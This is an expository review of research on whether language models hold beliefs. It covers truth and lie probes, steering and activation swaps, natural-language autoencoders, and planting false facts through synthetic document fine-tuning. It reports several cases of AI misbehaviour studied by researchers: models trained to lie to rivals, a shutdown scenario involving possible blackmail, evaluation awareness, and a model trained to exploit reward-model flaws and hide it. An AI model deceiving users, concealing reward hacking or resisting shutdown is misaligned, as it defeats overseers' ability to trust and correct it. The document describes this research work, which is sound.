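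In the games with allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. Training a probe for the required answer would therefore use the same activations and labels as training one for the true value, and would produce the same probe. In the games with rivals, the two labels are opposites. Every pair of games that the probe ranks correctly for one label, it ranks wrongly for the other, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. A probe that scores 0.006 as a detector of truth scores 0.994 as a detector of the required answer. The low score therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the true value, and the second probe shows that this value could still be recovered.

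The second probe must be using something in the activations besides the required answer and the user's identity, such as a record of the true value. Reversing the first probe's scores would give wrong results for the allies, and no weighted sum of the required answer and the user's identity gives the true value in all four rows of the table.

The labels don't determine which property a probe will detect. In the models where the first kind of probe was reversed, a probe trained on the same games at an earlier layer ranked rival games correctly. Two other models learned to give rivals the same value regardless of the truth. In these models, probes trained only on games with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer, so they were closer to detecting truth.

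In the clearest case, the model learned nothing from the game, and Jayabahu instead gave Llama 3.1 8B various written instructions to deceive rivals. Two probes were tested on games played under one of these instructions. The first had been trained on games with allies under that same instruction, and the second had been trained under a different one. Both were perfect on new games with allies, but on games with rivals the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A researcher who tested the probes only on games with allies could not have known which one detected the truth.

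The experiment has several limits. It uses one simple game with one-letter answers. The second probe had about twice as many examples as the first, and Jayabahu did not test whether this explains some of the difference between them. The second probe also required labeled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying. Above all, the prompt states the value, so the probe might be detecting a copy of that value rather than anything the model concluded.

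Jayabahu tried to address this last problem by making the model work out the value. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the flag is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The value is then 0, though the prompt doesn't state it. In a version of Gemma instructed to deceive, a probe trained on both kinds of user was at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas it could detect a stated value by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting the result of the comparison. But when the value had to be worked out, the models lied to rivals only some of the time, and three attempts to train one that lied reliably failed.

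The examiner's problem also arises inside the model in this game. If researchers trained a probe on the 100 easy questions, the labels would be the same for truth, the grader's marks and the teacher's opinions, so they would again need statements like the ones about the Great Wall and Pluto to tell them apart. Jayabahu's design could separate truth from the required answer. But even the probe that scored 1.000 can't separate the true value from the value stated in the prompt, because the two were the same in every game.

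Activations still have an advantage over answers, since a probe recovered the true value even though the model never gave it to a rival. For the kidney patients, though, even well-chosen cases might not be enough to isolate the model's own estimate. A probe trained on patients for whom that estimate matches the guideline could be detecting either. The two differ for thin patients, but researchers would need the model's own estimate to label those cases, and that estimate is what they wanted the probe to find. They could instead label the cases with records of who turned out to have the disease. But a probe trained on those labels might combine the activations into a better forecast than any the model relies on, as the forecaster did with the uncle's advice.

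## Whether the model uses the state that a probe finds

Suppose researchers did find the model's own estimate of 30 percent for a thin patient. The estimate might still have no effect on the model's answers, in which case it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use. To find out whether a model uses a state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answers change.

### How information can be readable and idle

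A hypothetical layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, which are both 1 for every true statement in a test and −1 for every false one. Later layers compute the answer from h₂ and do not use h₁. A probe that reads h₁ will score perfectly, but changing h₁ does not change any answer. Layers in real models have plenty of room for information that does not affect the current answer, because they also carry information for later tokens and other tasks.

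Researchers intervene on activations in three main ways. To remove a direction, they subtract whatever part of the activations lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · q)q

Here q is the direction, scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 1) and q is (0.6, 0.8), then h · q is 2.6 and h′ is (1.44, −1.08). A linear probe along q now gives 0 for every statement, so it can't separate true statements from false ones.

To steer a model, researchers add a direction v to its activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the size of the change.

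To swap activations, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy some of the activations from one run into the other. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and one group of units seems to hold the sum of the first two. On 2 + 3 + 4 the group should hold 5, and on 6 + 1 + 8 it should hold 7. Copying the group's activations from the second run into the first should make the network answer 7 + 4 = 11 instead of 9.

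If removing a direction doesn't change the model's answers, the model may not use that direction, or it may also store the information elsewhere. If adding a direction changes the answers, the model can respond to it, but a large addition can produce activations that no ordinary text would, and these can trigger computations the model doesn't normally perform. Swapping in activations from another input reduces this problem because the network itself produced them. Swapping also lets researchers predict a particular answer, which is less likely to occur by accident than just any change.

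### Scholars of the year 1500

A model playing Aristotle may deny that the Earth orbits the Sun. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses linear truth probes to study whether such role-play changes only the output or also what the model represents as true. *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), a short report on the web forum LessWrong, also tests whether the answers depend on the internal state that the probes read.

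Ghosh asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar in 1500. The models normally accepted 3 to 6 percent of a set of falsehoods that people believed at the time. In character, they accepted 41 to 89 percent, and the truth probes' readings also shifted toward "true". Someone who saw only the answers and the probe readings could reasonably conclude that the models had taken on the scholar's beliefs.

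Ghosh then removed the truth directions, which reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0 to 13 percent. If a persona had raised the share of accepted falsehoods from 5 to 65 percent, for example, the largest of these reductions would still leave it at about 57 percent. Readings from a probe at the position where the model generates its answer correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, but the probe accounted for only 1 to 18 percent of the persona's effect. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences.

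So a probe can follow a model's answers closely without having found what produces them. Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and the tests covered only linear probes. The models might represent truth in a form that no single direction captures, or in several places at once, in which case the removal missed the part that affects the answers. Or the persona might change the answers through something else, such as a representation of what a scholar in 1500 would say, and the shift in the truth readings would be a by-product. That shift would also be a reason to doubt that the probes measured the model's own opinion, which shouldn't change with the persona it adopts.

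Earlier interventions had seemed to support the view that models use truth directions. According to Friedman and Duede, Marks and Tegmark changed whether a model treats a statement as true. The findings are compatible, because a model might respond to a truth direction when researchers manipulate it, or rely on it to judge a plain statement in its own voice, without needing it to play a scholar.

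### Reported caution and cautious choices

One preference might explain both why a model describes itself as cautious and why it makes cautious choices. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested this by steering four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They added the same direction, at the same strength, while a model answered a questionnaire and, separately, while it played a game. One questionnaire covered general personality and the other covered willingness to take risks. In one game the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon. In both games, going further raises the possible gain and the possible loss.

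Most of the directions came from subtracting a model's average activations in one condition from its average in a contrasting one, such as descriptions of a bold person and a careful person. The table gives the median effect of four kinds of direction, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. Kocielnik and colleagues counted an effect as real only if it was above 3.5.

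| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a particular game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own bold and careful choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a person who takes or avoids risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles that never mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Directions from descriptions and profiles changed what the models reported about themselves, but never moved their choices past the threshold in any of 40 combinations of method, model and game. Directions from the models' own choices changed their choices but not their self-reports. Only directions from instructions seemed to affect both, and much of this was a shortcut, because "Flip as many cards as possible" is partly an instruction to pick large numbers. After directions for quantity and other surface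 cues were removed, the directions from instructions kept 32 percent of their effect on choices, compared with 74 percent for the directions from the models' own choices.

The directions that moved choices were almost perpendicular to those that moved questionnaire answers, so researchers could combine them freely. When they used both to push the same way, answers and choices moved together in 91 percent of cases. When they reversed the questionnaire direction, answers and choices moved in opposite directions in 69 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, so a model could describe itself as careful while playing boldly.

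This is good evidence that a model's self-description and conduct can agree without coming from a single state. It is weaker evidence about what happens without steering, because steering shows which directions can change an output, and the model may normally use others. The models are also small, and it may be unreasonable to expect a general taste for risk. Even people's risk-taking varies between areas of life, and directions from choices in one game kept only 7 percent of their effect in the other. Smolin and Wilder's finding that one hidden number predicts both statements and decisions doesn't conflict with this, since they asked about particular patients and players, not the model's character.

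Removing a direction may have no effect because other directions can substitute for it. In the same study, Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions from descriptions of risk-takers still changed questionnaire answers after they removed any one other family of directions, but removing all the other families together left 7 percent of the effect. Ghosh's truth directions could have had similar substitutes.

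### How many explanations fit one network

Rival accounts can fit the same behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a full view of the network would eliminate all but one, using networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to do this with simpler logical steps. One is to compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", and answer 1 if either is true. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate steps are true in the first method and false in the second, but both methods answer 0.

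The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit, or part of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each of the 85, they counted the ways to label its units as logical steps that matched the activations. The average was 535.8 per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two methods and looking for units that could carry the intermediate steps. They tested units by replacing their activations with those from another input. If some units hold "A or B", this swap should change the answer exactly as changing "A or B" would. Both methods passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements within the same network.

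As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from methods. No network had exactly one labeled circuit, and choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models, because nobody can list every circuit in a network with billions of weights. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, and they think it is up to others to show that the problem goes away with scale. But the problem may shrink as networks do more with the same weights, as language models must. In their experiments, networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. They also counted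 a circuit as valid if it could do the job alone, even if the discarded units contributed too. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for what it leaves out, which could rule out some of the competing explanations.

Many of the explanations counted place the same method in different units, and all of them agree on every answer, as different algorithms for adding hours do, so the count is also not a count of possible beliefs. The result would bear on belief if two explanations of a language model passed every swapping test, but the same units held what is true under one explanation and what a grader would accept under the other. Méloux and colleagues show that passing such tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique, so researchers would have to look for a rival explanation rather than assume there is none.

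### Which goal a mouse has

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, raise a similar doubt about goals. They start with a behavioral definition from MacDermott and colleagues, which says that a system has a goal to the extent that its decisions match what we would predict if it were pursuing that goal as well as possible. Under this definition, a mouse that keeps turning toward the cheese in a maze has the goal of reaching the cheese. But if a black hole replaced the cheese and swallowed the mouse whichever way it turned, even random wandering would reach the black hole as well as any other behavior, so it would be hard to tell from the mouse's movements whether it wanted to get there.

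Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on activations to distinguish networks trained with sparse feedback, such as a reward only on success, from networks trained with dense feedback at every step. They took sparse feedback to correspond to having a goal. But the classifiers could be detecting some other trace of the training method, so they have the same problem with labels as truth probes.

Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection applies to both approaches. A mouse that wants cheese may want this piece or any piece, now or later, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. Neither behavior nor a probe can identify the goal until someone has specified the alternatives, and these can always be specified further. They conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible, and that any score reflects how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

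The conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Most of the alternative goals predict different behavior, so an experimenter can test for them by replacing the cheese, delaying it, or moving it to another maze. Some vagueness will remain, as it does for people, but it may not matter. Someone who wants to know whether a model is trying to block access to its own weights usually doesn't need to know whether it would settle for delaying access by an hour. The argument does show that a classifier's "yes" means little until researchers say which rival goals they tested it against, and there are far more of these for a language model than for a mouse in a grid.

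### Activations put into words

A probe can find only the property it was trained to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that doesn't need a list of properties in advance. The tool consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The verbalizer receives the activations for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about them.
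2. The reconstructor receives only these paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original activations.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate, and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error.

The score is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction recovers. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. After initial training on another model's summaries of ordinary text, both copies scored between 0.3 and 0.4. After the main training, they scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

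This process doesn't reward the verbalizer for describing the model's thoughts correctly, and the verbalizer often invents details. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's statements about themes were more reliable than its statements about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighboring tokens.

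In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, Claude did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the verbalizer's text for that run included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can check this directly against what Claude believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such remarks became more or less frequent when they should. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness of a test if the verbalizer's text for any of those tokens did.

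- *Tests and real use.* More than 5 percent of transcripts showed awareness in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned a test in its own output. Among 50 transcripts of real programming work, only two showed it.
- *Steering.* The researchers made a direction by comparing activations for a prompt that described a test with activations for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
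- *Realism.* They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like messages from real users. The measure fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Together these checks make it very likely that the verbalizer was picking up something real about tests, but they are weaker evidence that Claude believed it was being tested. The two programming transcripts that showed awareness were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure can respond to tests as a topic. Some of the other remarks were only about a question having the format of a known exam. Steering toward the idea of a test and rewriting exam questions as casual messages would both change the measure even if Claude represented only what kind of text it was reading. Recognizing that a text looks like an exam is different from believing that one is being examined,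 although the remark about a scenario designed to manipulate is closer to such a belief.

These checks also don't show that the suspicion affected what Claude did about Kyle. A separate experiment comes closer to testing whether the model uses such a state. Claude's instructions stated that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the verbalizer's text so that even numbers earned a penalty, ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than with a random direction. The edit changed only how the text described the incentive, so the effect is hard to explain as a simple push toward certain words. However, the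 behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

In another case, they gave Claude a calculator rigged to return 492 for a sum that comes to 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before the calculator replied. Attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output, confirmed that Claude drew on both numbers but more strongly on its own answer. This is about as close as current methods come to finding a state that is accurate, internal and in use, though the evidence covers only a single sum.

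The tool has also helped in a case where researchers knew the answer. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide that it did so. AI agents with the tool could discover this without seeing the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so its information about the flaws might have come from its own weights rather than from the activations.

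Hidden beliefs remain hard to detect in general. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found that every activation-based detector they tried did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs than on models prompted to lie.

### Whether behavior should come first

Friedman and Duede think internal findings mean little until researchers know what the system does in a wide range of settings, just as nobody could work out from an ostrich feather that birds fly. They borrow the argument from Krakauer and colleagues, who made it about the brain.

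Their best example is a fish that finds objects in the dark by sensing distortions in its own electric field. When two of these fish meet, each adjusts its field to avoid jamming the other. Scientists studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realized only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

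Friedman and Duede treat the conversation as a language model's environment. Researchers can vary the training and standing instructions, the type of prompt, the tools available, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They also want the tests to be severe in the philosopher Deborah Mayo's sense, which means that a system would almost certainly fail a test of a hypothesis if the hypothesis were false. The 100 easy questions are not a severe test of whether an answerer aims at the truth, because the grade-seeker passes them too.

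Friedman and Duede show how an internal finding can mislead without this context. Williams looked for intentions in a model that was writing a rhyming couplet and had settled on "hat" as the last word. The rival word "cat" still influenced the line, which Williams took as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its plan in the way a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a second plan open and let it shape how they carry out the first. We can't tell from the activations alone whether the model is weakly committed or planning sensibly, but we might be able to tell from how it behaves when something blocks its first choice.

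Representationalists can accept much of this, since removing, adding and swapping activations are all tests of behavior. But they deny that behavior should have priority, and they can point out that researchers have complete access to a model's internals. The scholars of 1500 illustrate the value of that access. Their answers could not have shown that the truth directions played almost no part, however many questions Ghosh had asked them.

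But the tiny XOR networks show that researchers can have complete access to a network's numbers without knowing what they represent. Friedman and Duede are right that researchers need varied behavior to choose which rival interpretations to test, though some of those tests have to happen inside the model, as the representationalists argue.

For the kidney patients, researchers might start with a group of activations that seems to hold the model's own estimate. They could replace these with the activations from a patient at much higher risk and see whether the answers change. If the model is following the guideline, the answers shouldn't change, and this alone would suggest that the model doesn't use the estimate. The researchers could then tell the model that doctors have withdrawn the guideline and repeat the swap. If the answers now follow the copied estimate, the model was able to use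 its estimate all along but did so only after being told that the guideline was withdrawn.

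## Repeating a planted falsehood and believing it

Researchers who study a model's view of a kidney patient don't know in advance what that view is. They can avoid this problem by trying to plant a belief they chose and then testing whether the model holds it. A falsehood works best, because a model that believes it will give different answers from one that still believes the truth.

Suppose three copies of a model all say that cakes bake at 450°F, though the usual temperature is 350°F. The first has the claim in its prompt. Researchers edited the second's weights to link cakes with 450°F, and they trained the third on thousands of invented documents about baking at 450°F, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. The three copies may not all believe the claim, even though they give the same answer.

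### Belief, acceptance and fragments

Friedman and Duede discuss two alternatives to settled belief. One is acceptance, an idea they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. To accept a claim is to treat it as given for some purpose without believing it. A new employee whose manual specifies 450°F may set the oven to 450°F, plan the day's baking around it, and still use 350°F at home. What someone accepts depends on what they are trying to do, but their beliefs should stay the same at work and at home.

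The other alternative is fragmented belief, which the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have defended. On this view, a person uses some information for certain tasks and different, perhaps conflicting, information for others. A cook who learned in a bad kitchen might set the oven to 450°F out of habit, but cross out the same number as a mistake when proofreading a cookbook. The cook is sincere both times and has never noticed the conflict.

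### Three ways to plant a fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared three methods for planting false facts in Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They tried to plant 24 facts, one at a time, and for each they had a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true.

- *Prompting.* Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a user's message), each as convincing as possible. The researchers used whichever worked best.
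- *Direct editing.* A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights in a layer so that a subject leads to a new object, such as "cake baking" to "450°F". The researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims and edited them in.
- *Synthetic document fine-tuning.* A language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated the fact as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama to predict this text, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

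The facts came in four grades of plausibility. The cutoff in the table is the date at which a model's original training data end.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What the planted fact contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Specialist knowledge |
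| Before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed protections for abortion from the state constitution. | Reports of a recent event |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan before it took effect. | Nothing in the original training data |

### Using the claim

The tests of generality check whether a model uses a planted claim without being asked about it. For the cake claim, Slocum and colleagues had models write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial kitchens, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the claim only indirectly, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

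Prompted and document-trained models both used the planted facts widely, though they used egregious ones less in the practical tasks. Edited models mostly didn't use the planted facts. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favor prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology courses, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended them and cited the invented research. The edited model discussed both sides without mentioning the research.

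These tests distinguish using a claim from merely repeating it, but not belief from acceptance, because the employee with the manual would also estimate maintenance costs for an oven at 450°F. The edited model's isolated answers are closer to a very small fragment.

Direct questions are even worse at detecting when a model is only repeating a falsehood. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description instead of on varied documents. These models answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but were much less likely to use the falsehood in other reasoning. Training on varied documents seems to connect a falsehood to other things the model has learned, as one would expect of a belief.

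For events after the cutoff, the model's agreement with a planted falsehood is weak evidence that the planting had any effect. The researchers chose surprising real events and planted the claim that they never happened, and the original model often agreed with that claim before the planting.

### Challenging the claim

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether planted facts survive a challenge. They told models that they had just been trained on something false, and told them to answer according to what they actually believed. They asked models to find the mistakes in a text that agreed with the planted fact. They had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation.

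Prompted models often abandoned the planted claim, while document-trained models usually kept it, except for some of the egregious falsehoods. In reality, 59 percent of Kansas voters rejected the amendment. When Slocum and colleagues asked for the models' actual beliefs, the prompted model answered that the amendment had failed, but the document-trained model answered that it had passed by 52 percent to 48.

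Acceptance describes the prompted model well, because it used the claim when its instructions called for that and dropped it when they called for its own opinion. Belief fits the document-trained model better, but holding out against a challenge is not always a sign of belief. In the published Kansas debate, the opponent mainly argued that such a narrow win couldn't have changed the law so quickly. That is a poor argument, and anyone who believed in the win would have been right to reject it. A model might also hold out because it doesn't examine its answers. When the researchers had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think critically for up to 1,200 tokens, it changed sides in at most about 10 percent of cases. They suspect that its training had never rewarded it for questioning what it took to be true.

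A model that is only pretending can pass some of these tests. The forum post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that Llama scored 100 percent on four common measures of belief when a prompt told it to pretend that honey spoils quickly. Llama still scored nearly 100 percent when the prompt added that the model had just been trained on something false. Slocum and colleagues found that a pretending model did badly when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. The outcome may therefore depend on whether the challenge cancels the instruction to pretend or only casts doubt on the claim.

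Slocum and colleagues also trained models to pretend, using sample conversations in which a prompt labeled the planted claims as false and told the model to act as if they were true. When the researchers removed the prompt, the models gave the true answers again. Document-trained models keep giving the false answers without such a prompt, so they probably have not learned only to pretend on request.

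### The inverse-cube law

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama on documents that stated a false law of gravity. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the gravity between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as in Newton's law. After the training, Llama used the false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to criticize a text that stated the same law, it correctly identified the law as false.

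A settled belief in either law would not produce both responses. Acceptance could, if the model went along with the planted law when solving a problem and dropped it when looking for errors. But nobody had told the model to go along with the planted law, so it is unclear what purpose accepting it would have served. Fragmented belief fits the responses better, because the model had learned Newton's law from its original training and the cube law from the new documents, and different tasks may call up different laws, as with the cook who proofreads.

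This seems to be a wider problem for egregious facts. When the researchers showed models full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor document training made models reliably choose the false one for these facts. Planting a falsehood worked better when the original model had assigned a higher probability to the false answer on a multiple-choice question, with an R² near 0.6 on most tests.

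Reviewers may also criticize their own writing less than other people's. In another test, document-trained models were somewhat better at spotting a falsehood when the researchers attributed the text to a different model. The evidence about the fact was the same in both cases, so a single belief about the fact doesn't explain the difference.

### What probes find

Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements unrelated to the planted claims. They then counted how often the probe classified a planted claim as true and the original fact as false. It did so for most claims planted by prompting or by training on documents, but not for the most egregious ones.

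In a summary of the study, Slocum and colleagues take mistakes like these to suggest that a model genuinely believes the planted fact. Their prompting results give reason to doubt this. The probe also scored the prompted claims as true, yet the model gave them up under challenge. The probe may have detected whatever the model was treating as true at that moment, including claims it merely accepted. The probe's truth scores for planted claims also fell when the researchers told the prompted model to answer by what it actually believed, though they fell less for document-trained models.

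For a stricter test, they planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they planted nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true statements from false ones, counting the planted falsehoods as false, and then tested it on the one left out. Because some of the planted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

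This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods. Among the document-trained facts, it missed every event after the cutoff and three of the five before it. For the ones it missed, the researchers found no direction that both identified the falsehood and worked for other subjects.

Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieves the facts the probe flagged, because the probe could be using other differences. The synthetic documents contained words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did. When they broke one such probe down into simpler features, some of the features that counted toward truth responded to things being normal or traditional. But a person can remember being surprised by a fact and still believe it. Other features, which counted against truth, responded to hypothetical scenarios. These features suggest acceptance more strongly,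 since supposing something for the sake of argument is close to accepting it.

The planted facts that the probe missed are the ones the model is most likely to believe, but they were also the easiest to plant. The original model had learned little or nothing that conflicted with them, so a probe had less to detect.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every fact. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, putting a tagged statement of the relevant fact before each document, and tested the model on facts left out of training.

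An untrained model often follows a tagged fact, but its output usually cites the prompt as the source. So Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer toward the belief rate only if it followed the fact and neither the answer nor the written reasoning cited the prompt. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 percent for the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts. In a separate test, a user twice insisted that the claim was wrong. The original model maintained the claim in 0.6 percent of conversations and the trained model in 47 percent. Further reinforcement learning, which rewarded following the fact without citing the prompt, raised this to 55 percent.

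They also looked for signs of disbelief with a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they point toward. They applied it at the end of the tag and counted how many of the ten most prominent words had meanings such as "false" or "mistaken". The average for false facts was 0.534 in the original model and 0.013 in the trained one. For true facts, the averages were 0.007 and 0.010. In the trained model, such words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones.

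This could be belief. People often believe what a trusted source tells them, and the training may have turned the tag into such a source. The effect depended heavily on the tag. With another set of false statements, trained models averaged between 0.00 and 0.01 falsity words when the statements were inside the tag and between 0.31 and 0.34 when they were elsewhere in the system prompt. We should expect this difference if the tag works as a sign that a statement is true. But an actor absorbed in a part doesn't think "false" at every line either, so we should expect the same difference if the tag works as an instruction to take the statement for granted.

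Acceptance explains the behavior of a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, better than belief does. The model followed tagged facts about 90 percent of the time, but in at most 20 percent of cases it followed them without citing the prompt. Such frequent citation suggests acceptance, since a person who keeps adding "according to the manual" probably hasn't decided that the manual is right.

When Sutradhar and Roger write that a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. They also warn that the reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop mentioning the tag without changing what it believes. After this training, the model was less likely to defend facts that produced more falsity words, whereas before it there was no clear relation. So the lens may have picked up some doubt that the answers no longer expressed.

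They also found that planting a fact through documents can change other beliefs too. When asked whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real, the original model gave an average probability of 0.008. Models trained on documents about one false fact gave 0.343, and the model trained to use tags gave 0.116. The document-trained models had apparently become more credulous about unfamiliar names in general.

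### Varying the stakes

Slocum and colleagues ran a test close to what Friedman and Duede propose for the stakes. They described situations in which acting on a planted falsehood would cause real harm, and compared document-trained models with a model prompted to pretend the falsehood was true. For subtle falsehoods and falsehoods about events before the cutoff, the pretending model acted on the falsehood much less often than the document-trained models did. This result is their strongest evidence that the document-trained models did more than accept the falsehoods.

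The forum post describes a similar test with a different result. Its author trained Llama on 10,000 documents about bleach being a good sports drink, then asked it questions while posing as a dehydrated user with no Gatorade. The model mostly didn't recommend bleach. The author's main guess is that the training was too short. A commenter pointed out that the model also did poorly on ordinary questions about the claim, perhaps because some of the documents contradicted it.

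Another problem with using bleach is that a model could believe it is a good drink and still refuse to recommend it. Suppose the model's credence is 0.95, and poisoning the user would be 1,000 times as bad as helping the user would be good. The expected value of recommending bleach is then 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1,000, or about −49, so a cautious believer would refuse, just as a disbeliever would.

A better test would penalize both mistakes equally. Suppose a bakery must set its oven to either 350°F or 450°F, and the wrong choice ruins an order worth L points. A believer with a credence of 0.8 in 450°F expects to lose 0.2L at that setting and 0.8L at the other, and so chooses 450°F however large L is. An accepter has a credence of only 0.05 in 450°F but values following the manual, which says 450°F, at 10 points. Choosing 450°F raises the accepter's expected loss by 0.95L − 0.05L = 0.9L, so the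 accepter will choose it only while L is below about 11. Raising L from 5 to 500 would therefore change the accepter's answer but not the believer's.

### Varying the evidence

The experimenter would offer evidence that cakes bake best at 350°F, keeping the stakes fixed. A believer should move toward 350°F, and should move further in response to a controlled baking trial than to an anonymous comment. An accepter has no need to move, since it already thought 350°F was best and the manual still specifies 450°F.

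Slocum and colleagues got mixed results when they gave document-trained models evidence against a planted claim. When they pointed out conflicting facts about the world, the models usually found some vague way to reconcile them with the claim. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth, the models often gave up the claim, and more authoritative presentations generally had more effect. But search results that supported the falsehood swayed the unmodified model about as easily, so much of the change may come from a general tendency to accept search results. To control for this, the experimenter should also present equally good evidence against a fact that the model learned in its original training and is equally confident about. If the model believes the planted claim, it should give up the two about equally easily.

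The models were much less sensitive to the quality of evidence during training. They learned a fact equally well whether the documents cited invented experts and institutions, well-known ones, or none. Even a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to instill a falsehood weakened the effect only for the egregious facts. Someone who forms beliefs on evidence should take such a notice seriously. But people sometimes come to believe what they have heard often enough from a bad source, so the models may still have acquired a belief, though on poor grounds.

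To detect fragments, the experimenter would also present evidence in one kind of task before testing for its effect in another. The three accounts then make different predictions for a model that starts out answering 450°F.

| Change | Belief | Acceptance | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake becomes much more costly | Stays at 450°F | Moves to 350°F | No regular effect |
| Good evidence for 350°F appears | Moves toward 350°F in every task | Stays at 450°F while the purpose lasts | Moves mainly in the task where the evidence appeared |
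| The task changes from baking to proofreading, with the same purpose, stakes and evidence | Stays at 450°F | Stays at 450°F | May switch to 350°F |

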